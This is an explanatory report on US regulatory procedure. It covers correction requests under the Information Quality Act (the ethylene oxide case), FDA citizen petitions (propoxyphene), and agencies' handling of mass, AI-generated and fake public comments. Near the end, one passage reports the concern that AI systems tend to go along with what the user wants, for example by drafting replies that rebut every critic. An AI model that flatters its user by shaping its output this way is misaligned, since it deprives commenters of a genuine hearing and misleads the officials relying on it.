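The agency posts its plan for the review online, and this is the public's first chance to comment. At this stage, commenters can point out that a panel has no statistician, for example, or suggest a question for the reviewers. For a highly influential assessment, the agency should also release the draft for comment and hold a public meeting with the reviewers where feasible. It then publishes a written response to the reviewers' report.

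Commenting at this stage is probably more useful than requesting a correction later, because the reviewers can still change the assessment. Vought advised agencies to hold a second review if influential information changes significantly after the first, but agencies decide what counts as significant.

### The ethylene oxide challenge

Companies use the gas ethylene oxide to sterilise medical devices. In December 2016 the EPA published a new estimate of how much the gas raises lifetime cancer risk at a given concentration in air. The new estimate was about 60 times higher than the one it had used in 2006. In August 2018 the EPA used the new estimate in a national assessment of the health risks from air pollution.

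In its *Request for Correction under the Information Quality Act* (2018), submitted on 20 September, the American Chemistry Council, a trade association, asked the EPA to use values from a 2010 journal article that the council had sponsored. The EPA (2019) replied in December 2019 that it would deal with the request in a rulemaking on chemical plants. It answered the council's comments on that rule, but because a court deadline was approaching, it issued the rule in 2020 and left the request for later.

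In a memo for the EPA's research office, Cascio (2021) recommended denying the request because it identified no errors and offered no new scientific data. The EPA (2021) denied it on 13 December, 1,180 days after the council filed it. OMB set its 120-day limit seven months after the filing.

The council appealed in March 2022. The American Chemistry Council's *Request for Reconsideration of Agency Denial of Information Quality Act Request* (2022) went to a panel of three executives, who met on 18 May. The decision letter from the EPA (2022) describes the dispute over three scientific points:

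- **The shape of the risk curve.** The EPA had fitted two connected straight lines to data on exposed workers, with risk rising faster at low exposures. The council called this implausible. The EPA replied that the model fitted the data and followed its outside reviewers' advice.
- **The statistics.** The council alleged miscalculations and misleading graphs. The EPA defended its approach and said that the council's preferred model fitted the data poorly at low exposures.
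- **The choice of study.** The council said that the EPA had failed to use findings from other good studies of workers. The EPA replied that it had considered them, and that its choice had been through extensive peer review.

The EPA rejected the appeal on 22 July 2022. It noted that the council had already made these arguments before 2016, during public comment and peer review. The case therefore shows how hard it is to reopen an old scientific argument, but it is weaker evidence of how the EPA would treat a newly discovered mistake.

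The EPA also heard the council's arguments when it reopened the chemical plants rule to reconsider the estimate. After taking public comments, the agency kept the estimate in December 2022 (EPA, 2022). Industry groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the agency's use of the estimate in 2024, according to Vargas's *EPA Proposed Rescinding Ethylene Oxide Emissions Standards for Commercial Sterilizers* (2026).

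### How many requests succeed

Few people use the procedure. GAO's *Information Quality Act* (2015) found 87 requests on the websites of 30 agencies for fiscal years 2010 to 2014. The Department of the Interior, the EPA and the Department of Health and Human Services received 61 of them. Trade associations and advocacy groups filed 50, private citizens 16, businesses 13 and local governments 6. GAO could not identify who sent the other two.

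Agencies made the full correction in 11 cases and a partial one in 15, so about 30 percent of requesters got at least part of what they asked for. That figure overstates how well the procedure worked, because a partial correction typically clarified the wording and left the underlying data unchanged, and some of the full corrections were trivial. For instance, the patent office took two weeks to fix mislabelled images in a database. Agencies made no correction in 59 cases, although they handled 15 of those through another process, such as a rulemaking. The remaining two cases were still pending.

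Requesters appealed 19 times, and GAO found no appeal that had produced a correction. Two were undecided when it reported.

Older totals of correction requests can be misleadingly high. Agencies reported more than 24,000 requests in fiscal year 2003, but nearly all were routine changes to flood insurance maps, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency later stopped counting. The Congressional Research Service put the number of substantive requests that year at about 35. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Quality* page lists no correction requests from 2003 to 2022.

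More recent figures are less detailed. OMB's *Information Quality Act Reporting Code and Analysis Repository* explains that OMB did not collect data annually between 2019 and 2022 and that it asked agencies in 2023 for data from the missing years.

### Why courts have refused to enforce the Act

The leading case is *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006). A federal health institute had said that eating less sodium lowers blood pressure. The Salt Institute, a trade group, and the US Chamber of Commerce requested the data behind the claim and sued when the government refused. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the Act gives outsiders no legal right to information or to its correctness, so the two groups had no injury on which to base a lawsuit.

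The court's reading follows the text of the Act, which instructs OMB and the agencies but does not mention lawsuits. In 2004, a federal judge in Minnesota had also rejected claims under the Act in litigation over management of the Missouri River. A former head of OMB's regulatory office told GAO that such rulings took away most of the Act's momentum, because people saw little point in filing requests.

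An outsider can still challenge the same science by suing over a rule that relies on it, as the ethylene oxide companies did. But someone who objects only to a misleading report usually has no recourse after losing an appeal to the agency.

### Correction or delay

Supporters of the Act want to strengthen it. Bakst (2020) argues that it can make government information more accurate but has fallen short because agencies have too much discretion and too little accountability. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, complained in its *CEI Letter to OMB* that NASA and the EPA had not answered requests it filed in 2019, despite the 120-day limit. A bill described in a Senate committee report would have required OMB to apply the quality standards explicitly to rules and guidance.

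Critics think companies use the Act to obstruct regulation. In a report for the Center for Progressive Regulation, Clune and her co-authors argued that industry filed requests to delay overdue rules and to attack how agencies handle scientific uncertainty. The law professor Sidney Shapiro (2005) told Congress that agencies already had ways to check and correct data, so the Act mainly added delay and took staff away from other work.

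The ethylene oxide case gives each side some support. The council waited more than three years for an answer, which is the sort of treatment Bakst and the think tank complain about. The EPA's scientists had to go back over arguments they had already answered, as Shapiro feared. But the request did not stop the EPA from issuing its 2020 rule or using its estimate. With fewer than 20 requests a year across the government, the procedure is unlikely to be a major cause of delay overall, though a single request could take up much of a small office's time.

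Groups outside industry also file requests. PEER, the public employees' environmental group, filed six of the 87 requests that GAO counted, and has used the Act on subjects including artificial turf. Even a written refusal from the agency may be useful to a group that cannot afford a lawsuit.

### Restoring Gold Standard Science

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025). It sets nine criteria for government science, including reproducibility, openness about uncertainty and unbiased peer review. The White House science office issued guidance on the criteria in June, and agencies had to report on how they were applying them.

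Parts of the order repeat older policy: Vought had already told agencies in his memo to publish the computer code behind their analyses where the law allows. The order goes further by barring staff from using the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for internal deliberations to withhold models behind influential information, unless the agency head approves in writing. That should help commenters who need a model's code to test a safety finding.

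The order also discourages "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" unless the law requires them or they are otherwise relevant. This could change safety findings considerably, because agencies often choose cautious assumptions when the evidence is uncertain. Agencies must also review their actions from the previous administration for consistency with the order.

Complaints about violations of the order go to a senior appointee in each agency, who can have information corrected under the Information Quality Act's procedures and refer staff for discipline. The order makes this internal process the only way to deal with violations, unless another law provides otherwise, and gives outsiders no right to enforce the order in court. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis* quotes a senior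 fellow who called the order a "sea-change". The order could make agencies correct errors faster, but it also gives an appointee who dislikes a finding considerable power over the scientists who produced it.

No one appears to have published a count of complaints under the order. The EPA's treatment of ethylene oxide since then is at least consistent with the order's approach to precaution. In March 2026 the agency proposed to rescind several 2024 emission standards for sterilisation plants, partly because it now considers its own 2016 cancer estimate unreliable. It called the model and the statistical upper limit behind the estimate overly conservative, and said that other choices could have made the estimated risk up to five times lower. The EPA also cited newer evidence and argued that the Clean Air Act had never allowed the risk review behind the standards. Vargas's account of the proposal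 does not attribute it to the order.

Recent measurements show how much depends on the estimate. In August 2026 the Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an advocacy group, and its research partners sampled the air at three residential sites in Port Neches and Groves, Texas. The five-day averages were 172, 75 and 50 parts per trillion (ppt). The EPA treats a lifetime cancer risk above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, which corresponds to 11 ppt under the 2016 estimate. If risk is proportional to concentration, the other estimates give very different limits:

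| Cancer estimate | Concentration at a risk of 1 in 10,000 | Texas sites above it |
|---|---|---|
| Used by the EPA in 2006 | About 660 ppt | None |
| Published in 2016 | 11 ppt | All three |
| Five times lower than in 2016 | 55 ppt | Two |

Five days of sampling cannot establish anyone's lifetime exposure, and whether the air is acceptable could depend on which estimate the EPA adopts. The sterilisation industry's association, EOSA (2026), devoted a volume of its comments on the proposal to arguing that the 2016 estimate is not the best available science.

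People who live near these plants may also have less information to challenge. *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* (Mulkey, 2026) reported in August that the agency's cancer risk estimates, on which communities had relied for decades, were missing this year. Residents cannot obtain the missing estimates through a request for correction, which applies only to information an agency has disseminated. Executive Order 14303 directs agencies to release influential analyses they already hold, but residents cannot sue under it to make the EPA do so.

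## Petitioning the FDA over drug safety

A request for correction can change what an agency publishes about a drug, but it cannot take the drug off the market. To seek that, an outsider can file a citizen petition with the FDA. The agency's rules, in eCFR's *Initiation of administrative proceedings*, allow any interested person to ask it to issue, amend or revoke a regulation or order, or to take or refrain from any other administrative action. A petitioner can ask the FDA to withdraw a drug, add a warning to its label or refuse to approve a new one. Petitions can also concern unapproved products. RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, a newsletter for drug regulation professionals, reported that a drug safety group had petitioned against the marketing of unapproved compounded peptides.

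### What to file and what happens next

CustomsMobile's *Citizen petition* reproduces the full regulation on petitioning the FDA. Petitioners don't have to be American citizens. They must state exactly what they want the FDA to do and, if they want it to change a regulation, supply the new wording. They must give all the facts and legal arguments they rely on, include representative information they know of that hurts their case, and sign a statement that they have done so. They must also describe the environmental effects of the request or claim an exemption, but they need to cover economic effects only if the FDA asks. An ordinary letter of complaint doesn't count as a petition, and the writer can't challenge the FDA's handling of it in court.

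The FDA gives each petition its own docket, where anyone, including the manufacturer, can comment publicly for or against it. A commenter who wants a different remedy, such as a warning when the petitioner wants a ban, has to file a separate petition. Until the FDA rules, the petitioner can usually add evidence or change the request without permission.

The FDA must respond to a petition within 180 days. It can approve the petition, deny it, or dismiss it if later events have made it moot. It can also send a tentative response explaining why it has not reached a decision, and "other agency priorities" is an acceptable reason. The regulation sets no deadline for a final decision after a tentative response, so a petitioner may wait years for one.

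### The propoxyphene petition

Propoxyphene was an opioid painkiller sold under names such as Darvon and, combined with acetaminophen (paracetamol), Darvocet. The FDA approved it in 1957. In 1978 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked the government to ban it or restrict it tightly. The government refused, partly because the manufacturer, Eli Lilly, promised to educate doctors about the dangers. An official review later found that Lilly's sales representatives had failed to stress the warnings in most of their visits and had left samples in at least half of them.

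The group tried again on 28 February 2006, a year after Britain had announced that it would phase the drug out. Public Citizen's *Petition to ban all Propoxyphene (Darvon) products* made three main arguments:

- **Deaths.** Medical examiners had reported 2,110 accidental deaths involving propoxyphene from 1981 to 1999, in counties with about a third of the American population.
- **Weak benefit.** In one trial, 63 percent of patients got effective relief from acetaminophen alone, against 42 percent of those who took a smaller dose of acetaminophen with propoxyphene.
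- **Heart damage.** The body turns most of the drug into a substance that is more toxic to the heart and takes about three times as long to clear.

The petition's evidence was weakest for people who took the drug as directed. Many of the deaths followed overdoses, and by the petition's own account, examiners had found other drugs in 93 percent of the 1999 cases. Its table of blood levels included only four people who took no more than the recommended dose.

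Public Citizen sued the FDA in June 2008, after more than two years without a ruling. It argued that the FDA had broken the law by missing the six-month deadline, according to the Associated Press's *FDA Sued for Failure to Act on Risky Painkiller*. The FDA took the petition to a panel of outside advisers on 30 January 2009. They voted 14 to 12 against keeping propoxyphene on the market, but generally agreed that more information about its effects on the heart would help.

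In July 2009 the FDA denied the petition, saying that the drug's benefits at recommended doses outweighed its risks "at this time", as Pharmaceutical Processing World reported. The agency ordered a stronger warning about overdoses and required the manufacturer to study the drug's effects on the heart, using a power Congress had granted in 2007. A month later Public Citizen asked the agency to reconsider, quoting someone who had decided the question three decades earlier and would now have decided it differently.

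The manufacturer began with a preliminary trial to find a safe high dose for the main study. Healthy volunteers took propoxyphene or a placebo for 11 days while researchers tracked the QT interval, the time the heart's lower chambers take to fire and reset electrically with each beat. According to the FDA (2010), drugs that lengthen the interval by more than 20 milliseconds are substantially more likely to cause dangerous heart rhythms. Propoxyphene lengthened it by up to 29.8 milliseconds on average at 600 milligrams a day, the highest dose on the label, and by up to 38.2 milliseconds at 900 milligrams. The trial was halted over safety concerns before anyone took a higher dose.

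On 19 November 2010 the FDA asked companies to withdraw propoxyphene. Pink Sheet's *Propoxyphene Marketing Halted By FDAAA-Required QT Safety Study* notes that it was the first drug to leave the market because of a safety study required under the 2007 law. The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that Sidney Wolfe, who had signed the petition for Public Citizen, called for congressional hearings and said the FDA had acted too late.

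The trial supplied the evidence the petition lacked by testing the recommended dose directly. Public Citizen could hardly have run it, but the FDA could make the manufacturer pay for it. The petition still helped by leading to the advisory meeting where the panel asked for more heart data. Petitioners who lack crucial evidence might do well to also request a study in case the FDA refuses a ban.

But Britain had acted without the heart study. Its regulators considered the deaths unacceptable for a drug whose benefit was "poorly established", and could find no group of patients for whom the benefits might outweigh the risks. The two governments disagreed partly about how much proof of harm they needed before withdrawing a weak painkiller. Waiting for more proof probably led to more deaths. The Associated Press's *FDA orders overdose warnings for Darvocet* (2009) cited a British study estimating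 that the phase-out there had prevented 349 deaths.

### How often petitions succeed

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Petitioning the FDA to Improve Pharmaceutical, Device and Public Health Safety*, examined 1,915 petitions filed from 2001 to 2013. Manufacturers filed most of them, usually against other manufacturers. Individuals, non-profit organisations and others outside the industry filed only 346, of which 130 concerned drugs. By March 2016 the FDA had issued final decisions on 204 of the 346, after an average of 2.85 years, and 127 were still pending.

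The FDA granted at least one substantive request, such as a label change, in 23 of the 204 cases, or about 11 percent. That figure overstates the success of safety petitions, because four of the 23 sought permission for health claims about foods or vitamins. The FDA fully granted only one petition for substantial safety action on a prescription drug, Public Citizen's request to ban the weight-loss drug sibutramine. That petition relied on early results from a large heart trial and reports of harm to patients.

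Most refusals concerned the evidence. Of 157 petitions the FDA rejected at least partly on scientific or factual grounds, it disagreed with the petitioner's interpretation of the data in 69 and found the data insufficient in 65. It turned down one petition that relied on individual case reports, personal experience and testimonials. In eight cases it accepted the petitioner's analysis but thought the benefits of acting were too small to justify the cost or risk. For example, it decided that inspecting every stent and heart valve would be too expensive.

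Chen and colleagues recommend working with an organisation that has regulatory and scientific expertise. Organisations or physicians submitted 17 of the 23 successful petitions, but the paper does not give success rates by type of petitioner. Petitions from two state attorneys general are more suggestive. Four lacked empirical data and failed, while two that used data from an academic drug safety group or Public Citizen succeeded in part.

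The FDA calls petitions against pending generic drugs "505(q) petitions," after the section of the drug law that governs them. Its *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* lists their outcomes separately. The report does not name the petitioners, though rival manufacturers probably filed most of the petitions.

| | Petitions from outside the industry, filed 2001–2013 | 505(q) petitions, resolved in fiscal years 2008–2023 |
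|---|---|---|
| Final decisions | 204 | 257 |
| Granted in full | 5 | 10 |
| Granted in part | 39, of which 18 had a substantive result | 58 |
| Denied | 160 | 189 |
| Time to decide | 2.85 years on average | 150-day deadline, which the FDA generally met |

By the loosest measure, the FDA granted at least part of 22 percent of the petitions in the first group and 26 percent of those in the second. This difference is small, and the figures cover different years, so they are poor evidence that companies make better arguments. The difference in waiting time is much larger.

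These counts also miss indirect effects. The propoxyphene petition would count as a failure because the FDA denied it, although the drug came off the market 16 months later. Conversely, the FDA might have changed some labels without a petition.

### Petitions that delay generic drugs

A brand-name drug company can profit from a petition it expects to lose if the petition delays a cheaper generic. Just before the FDA approves the generic, the company might argue that the agency should first require another test of whether the generic works in the same way. For a drug with $365 million in annual sales, each day of delay protects about $1 million in sales, enough to pay for a lot of legal work. The FDA's *Amendments to Regulations on Citizen Petitions, Petitions for Stay of Action* (2016) acknowledges that such petitions can help the agency's scientists if they arrive early, but objects to late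 ones that raise no valid issue.

In September 2007 Congress added section 505(q) to the drug law, which forbids the FDA to delay a generic because of a petition unless the agency finds a delay necessary to protect public health. Petitioners must certify when they first learned of the information they rely on, which makes it harder to save an argument for the last moment. The FDA can also reject a petition at once if its main purpose is delay and it raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue on its face. The FDA originally had 180 days to decide, which Congress shortened to 150 in 2012. The agency cannot meet this deadline with a tentative response, as it can the 180-day deadline for other petitions, and it cannot extend the deadline even if the petitioner agrees.

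In 2019 the FDA issued guidance saying it would refer petitions to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, if they were meant mainly to cause delay. The FDA's *Fifteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* describes one referral. The FDA received that petition on 8 November 2021 and answered it in five weeks.

Few petitions now delay an approval. The FDA reported no delays in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, when it approved more than 1,600 generic and similar applications. The FDA's *Annual CDER Reports to Congress* mentions a 28-day delay to one application in 2016 and none in 2017. The reports begin after the law changed, so they can't show how much delay the change prevented.

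Companies also seem to be filing fewer of these petitions. The FDA resolved 28 in 2017 and received four in 2023. But a narrower definition may explain part of the drop. The law firm Finnegan (2019) explains that, under the 2019 guidance, a petition falls under section 505(q) only if the FDA's target date for deciding on the competing drug comes within the 150 days.

The deadline has disadvantaged health advocates. The FDA told Congress that it has met the 150-day limit partly by taking staff away from other work, including other citizen petitions. The agency can therefore answer a company's objection to a rival before it answers a warning about a drug already in use. With only four 505(q) petitions a year, this should be less of a problem than it was in 2017.

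### What a refused petitioner can do

A petitioner can ask the FDA to reconsider, but the record normally closes on the day of the decision, so new evidence has to go in a new petition. The petitioner can also sue, and a court would review the FDA's reasons under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. Judges would generally look at the evidence in the docket, so petitioners should file every study they might need before the FDA rules. To sue, they also need a plaintiff with a concrete injury, such as a patient who has to take the drug. *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the greenhouse gas case, began with a petition the EPA had refused. The challengers won, though the Supreme Court said that judges should give an agency a lot of leeway when it declines to make a rule.

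A lawsuit over delay can force the FDA to answer a petition but not to grant it. Healy (2009), writing in the Los Angeles Times, credited Public Citizen's suit with prompting the FDA to rule on propoxyphene, but the agency denied the petition. A tentative response makes such a suit harder, because it satisfies the 180-day rule and the petitioner would probably have to show that the whole wait was unreasonable. For most 505(q) petitions, a court must dismiss any suit filed before the FDA decides or the 150 days run out.

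### Choosing between a petition and a comment

Someone who comments on a proposed FDA rule has to accept the agency's subject and timetable. The comment period is normally 60 days, and federal regulations allow the FDA to shorten it to as few as ten. A petitioner can raise any question within the FDA's authority at any time. Public Citizen could therefore respond to Britain's recent action by filing a petition in 2006, without waiting for the FDA to propose anything.

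The petitioner has to do much more of the work, however. A commenter can succeed by finding one serious error in an analysis the agency has already published, but a petitioner has to assemble the whole case against a drug, often without the manufacturer's unpublished data. The drug stays on sale if the FDA finds the evidence inconclusive. The agency also has less reason to hurry, because it can leave a petition pending for years, whereas it can't finish a rule without addressing the significant comments. A comment is therefore usually the better choice when the FDA is already proposing a rule on the same risk.

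## Sorting comments when many are copied, automated or fake

Agency staff have to find the significant comments on a rule before the agency can answer them. On a well-known rule, they may be looking for a few dozen among tens of thousands of letters, many of them copies. If they miss one, a court may send the rule back to the agency.

### From the inbox to the published response

*What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted* (Gehrke and Paz, 2024) describes how the EPA sorts comments. Each proposed rule has a working group of scientists, lawyers and programme staff, which controls the docket and screens comments for material it shouldn't publish, such as confidential business information. After the deadline, staff or contractors gather copies of the same form letter, split longer comments into separate points, and match each point with the section of the rule it would change. They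 also group similar arguments so that a specialist can answer them together.

The specialist considers whether a point is relevant, whether the agency has already dealt with it, and whether there is a scientific, economic or legal reason to accept it. The agency's lawyers look for signs that a commenter may sue and check that the draft responses are well reasoned. The agency then publishes its responses by theme, often with the code numbers of the comments each one covers.

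Contractors may know less about a rule than the staff who wrote it, and they sometimes misread a point or attach it to the wrong section. Commenters can make this less likely by giving each objection its own heading. Each objection should also make sense by itself, because the toxicologist who reads page 2 of a comment may never see page 1.

### Mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments

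In June 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States adopted a recommendation on three kinds of comment that make sorting harder. Mass comments arrive in large volumes, often as identical or nearly identical letters from an organised campaign. Computer-generated comments are written by software. Falsely attributed comments carry the names of people who did not submit them.

A comment can be all three at once, for instance if a campaign has a chatbot write thousands of letters and signs them with names from a stolen customer list. If real supporters read the letters and send them under their own names, the comments are still computer-generated but not falsely attributed.

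| Kind of comment | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | Warn officials of public resistance, or of a problem many people share | Make a weak technical argument stronger through repetition |
| Computer-generated | Raise a valid point that the agency must answer; add to the workload; cite evidence that does not exist | Show how many people hold a view |
| Falsely attributed | Mislead officials when the speaker's identity matters, as with a worker's account of a factory; harm the person named | Change whether a calculation is correct |

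The Conference took no position on how much weight agencies should give to the number of comments, and two of its senior fellows disagreed in separate statements. Richard Pierce wrote that letters merely stating support or opposition have no value in an agency's decision, and that their number cannot reliably measure public opinion. Nina Mendelson agreed that rulemaking is not a plebiscite, but argued that ordinary people's views are relevant when a law asks an agency to weigh values. One of her examples was a Coast Guard plan for live-fire zones in the Great Lakes, which the Coast Guard considered justified and low in risk but eventually abandoned. She thought it would have discovered the public's resistance if it had seriously asked for comments. She also accepted that public affection for an animal does not help determine whether it is endangered.

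Her argument fits the distinction between a safety finding and a policy choice. Ten thousand letters cannot show what dose of a solvent damages the liver, but they might reasonably influence how large a safety margin regulators require, if the law leaves that open.

### The net neutrality docket

In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The proposal drew more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

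Both sides benefited from the fraud. The industry group Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on a campaign for repeal that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments, or about 50 cents each. A 19-year-old student in California submitted more than 7.7 million fake comments in favour of keeping the rules, and investigators could not trace another 1.6 million on the same side.

The industry group had hired six marketing firms to recruit supporters with prizes such as gift cards. Instead, the firms made up comments and used real consumers' names without their consent, as Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) explains. One firm took its information from a data breach. Three firms agreed to pay a total of $4.4 million. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, but criticised the campaign's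 organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's role.

According to internal documents, the campaign was meant to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. But the number of comments probably did not decide the outcome. About 9.3 million fake comments supported keeping the rules and 8.5 million supported repealing them, and the FCC still repealed them.

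Randolph May, another senior fellow of the Administrative Conference, had commented in every net neutrality proceeding for 15 years. He wrote that the flood of comments often overwhelmed the FCC's filing system and made it almost impossible to search for those containing useful data. That would have hindered outsiders as well as officials, since commenters often look for other people's evidence to support or rebut.

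### Who runs campaigns and how the EPA answers them

Most campaigns seem to involve real supporters. In *Public Pressure*, the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord analysed millions of comments from 2005 to 2020, matching letters to campaigns with methods like those used to detect plagiarism. He found that 100 organisations had mobilised more than 80 percent of all comments. Most were public interest groups that lobby in the same coalitions. Astroturf campaigns, which disguise a private interest as a popular movement, were rare and almost always arose in opposition to a large public interest campaign. They can still be large. The broadband industry's campaign, which fits that description, produced millions of comments.

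Few groups can afford a big campaign, so the size of a docket depends heavily on which issues those groups choose. A dangerous solvent that none of them has taken up may attract hardly any comments. Judge-Lord found that most commenters supported draft policies under President Obama and opposed them under President Trump, which he attributes to the partisan leanings of the groups that organise campaigns. Both findings are good reasons not to treat a comment count as a poll.

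Steven Balla and colleagues studied how the EPA handled about 1,000 comment campaigns on 21 rules it proposed between 2012 and 2016. According to a summary that one of the researchers wrote for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, the median campaign produced 408 submissions, but a few very large ones raised the average to 10,487. The average letter was 223 words long. Of the 691 campaigns in the summary's list of sponsors, environmental groups ran 411 and industry ran 198.

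The researchers compared 720 campaigns with 417 comments that companies and other organisations had written themselves:

| | Mass campaigns | Organisations' own comments |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged in the EPA's responses | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of references to each | 3 | 14 |
| Consistency between requested and actual changes | 26% | 42% |

The last row covers five features of each rule, such as which substances it regulated and when it took effect. The results in that row do not prove that the EPA preferred organisations' arguments. Supporters of regulation who ran campaigns mostly wanted stricter rules, while regulated companies often asked for things that may be easier to grant, such as a later deadline. Some requests also match changes the agency would have made anyway. But the number of references suggests that the EPA found more to discuss in the longer comments, as one would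 expect if it was looking for evidence.

### Emails about gas heaters in Los Angeles

Large numbers of comments may matter more to a local board. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, considered rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its staff estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths by making the air cleaner. The board normally gets a handful of comments on an agenda item. It received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules, and then rejected them by seven votes to five.

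A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. Public affairs consultant Matt Klink had hired the company. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

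The district's staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails, and five replied. Two said they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. The sample is so small that, even if the five had been chosen at random, the share of emails sent without permission could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The five also chose to reply, and people surprised to find a letter in their name may be more likely to do so. The district considers the result inconclusive, according to Takemura in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*.

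Staff had other reasons to be suspicious. Several messages came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Another message thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had written. It is less clear that AI wrote the emails. CiviClick's chief executive has denied using AI in this campaign, although the company offers AI tools to clients.

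Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform had made "the ultimate difference", and agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. The board was also under pressure from almost 40 local governments that opposed the rules and a federal prosecutor who had threatened to sue. A single changed vote would have produced a tie, so the emails could have decided the result even if they were not the main reason for it.

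The South Coast board's elected and appointed members may reasonably want to know how many local people object to a fee. False names therefore do more harm there than in a dispute over toxicology, because the emails are partly meant to show how many people object. Other local bodies have had similar trouble. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people named as opponents of air quality rules said they had never sent the comments. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails about a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not written them.

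### The counter on regulations.gov

Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the number of comments that regulations.gov reported without writing more comments or inventing names. Commenters who attached a file could state how many people or entities it represented, and the website added any number up to 999,999 to the public count. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on a Bureau of Land Management docket, where the count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

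Journalists had been relying on these counts. They reported that 500,000 people had commented on a White House proposal to change the rules for federal grants. The website showed 496,606 comments, but the agency had posted only 164,654.

The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September. Six days later it relabelled the count to show that it includes unpublished submissions. It has not corrected the old figures. A technical order about one model of Airbus aircraft still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad cannot prove that somebody inflated the larger number, but they cannot think of another explanation.

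A large gap between the number of comments received and the number posted can also have a harmless explanation. The EPA received 121,798 comments on a rule about protected waters and posted 2,095, but 47 of those posted were single letters that each represented a whole campaign. Marcum and Haddad also checked a random sample of 300 proposed rules and found that the two numbers were close for most of them. A reader who wants to know how much interest a rule attracted should compare both numbers and look for representative letters before quoting either.

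### Agencies that use AI to read comments

Some agencies now use AI to sort public comments. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), an excerpt from a Bloomberg article, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to classify whether each commenter supports a proposal, opposes it or is neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn rules made with such tools. The law requires agencies to reason their way to a decision, and people generally cannot understand how current AI systems reach their conclusions.

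Public comment isn't a vote, so sentiment is an odd thing to measure. An agency mainly needs to know whether a commenter has found a mistake, and even a supporter of the rule may have found one.

The more serious legal risk is probably a missed comment. If 50 of 30,000 comments raise significant points and the software finds 98 percent of them, it will miss one on average. Staff who then read 300 of the rejected comments at random would have about a 1 percent chance of finding it. The unanswered objection in *Ohio v. EPA* may have come from a single comment. Human readers also miss things, and a contractor who has read 2,000 form letters may do worse than the software. Agencies could reduce the risk by having people read every long or unusual comment, however the software classifies it.

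In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida is more concerned about agencies using AI to write their replies. An agency could publish a detailed answer to every comment without anyone there having thought about even the best ones. It could also instruct the software to reject all criticism. An employee given the same instructions might start to doubt them while writing the reply, but AI systems tend to go along with what the user wants. Aida acknowledges the objection that officials often become attached to a proposal early and may not listen to critics anyway. She suggests that agencies disclose when they use AI on comments, and perhaps which models and prompts they use. This would take little effort, and a prompt instructing the software to rebut every critic would be useful evidence for anyone challenging the rule.

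### Possible responses and their costs

Deduplication software finds comments with nearly the same wording, so staff can read one copy and then look only at the differences. The Administrative Conference recommends a shared tool for all agencies. It also suggests that agencies could post one representative letter from a campaign if they report the total number received and explain how people can confirm that their own comments arrived. The main danger is that a useful addition gets lost. If a nurse adds a paragraph about her patients to a form letter, that paragraph may be the only new evidence in 10,000 copies.

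AI makes deduplication harder because it can write a different letter for every supporter. GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026) describes how this affected the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), whose proposed rule on digital assets has 44,821 comments on regulations.gov. Some commenters said they had used AI, while others complained that AI-written "spam" would drown out their concerns. The IRS has software that finds near-duplicates, which helped with this rule, but it has used it on only about five rules, and officials sometimes find it quicker to sort comments by hand. They had enough staff to handle the digital assets comments and said the volume did not substantially change their timetable, so the problem seems manageable so far. A tool that grouped comments by argument might work better than one that compares wording. The IRS has no AI tool for this, and its lawyers would first need to decide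 whether using one complied with the Administrative Procedure Act.

Identity checks target bots and false names. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay written soon after ChatGPT appeared, explains that regulations.gov uses a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software. Organisations that submit comments in bulk need an access key and can send at most 500 an hour. At that rate, the California student would have needed about 21 months to submit 7.7 million comments, but a campaign could send 20,000, as many as the Los Angeles board received, in 40 hours. A CAPTCHA also doesn't show whether the person who passes it is using their real name.

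Requiring proof of identity would catch more impostors but could also silence honest people. A worker who reports that a factory switches off its ventilation at night may need to stay anonymous. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* mentions a compromise in which an agency verifies people and then lets them comment anonymously, though fear of a data leak might still deter some of them. The Administrative Conference recommends that people who find their names on comments they did not send be able to have those comments removed or made anonymous, even after the deadline. Ordinary commenters would not have to do anything extra. If the agency relies on a comment sent under someone else's name, the Conference says it should keep an anonymous copy in the docket.

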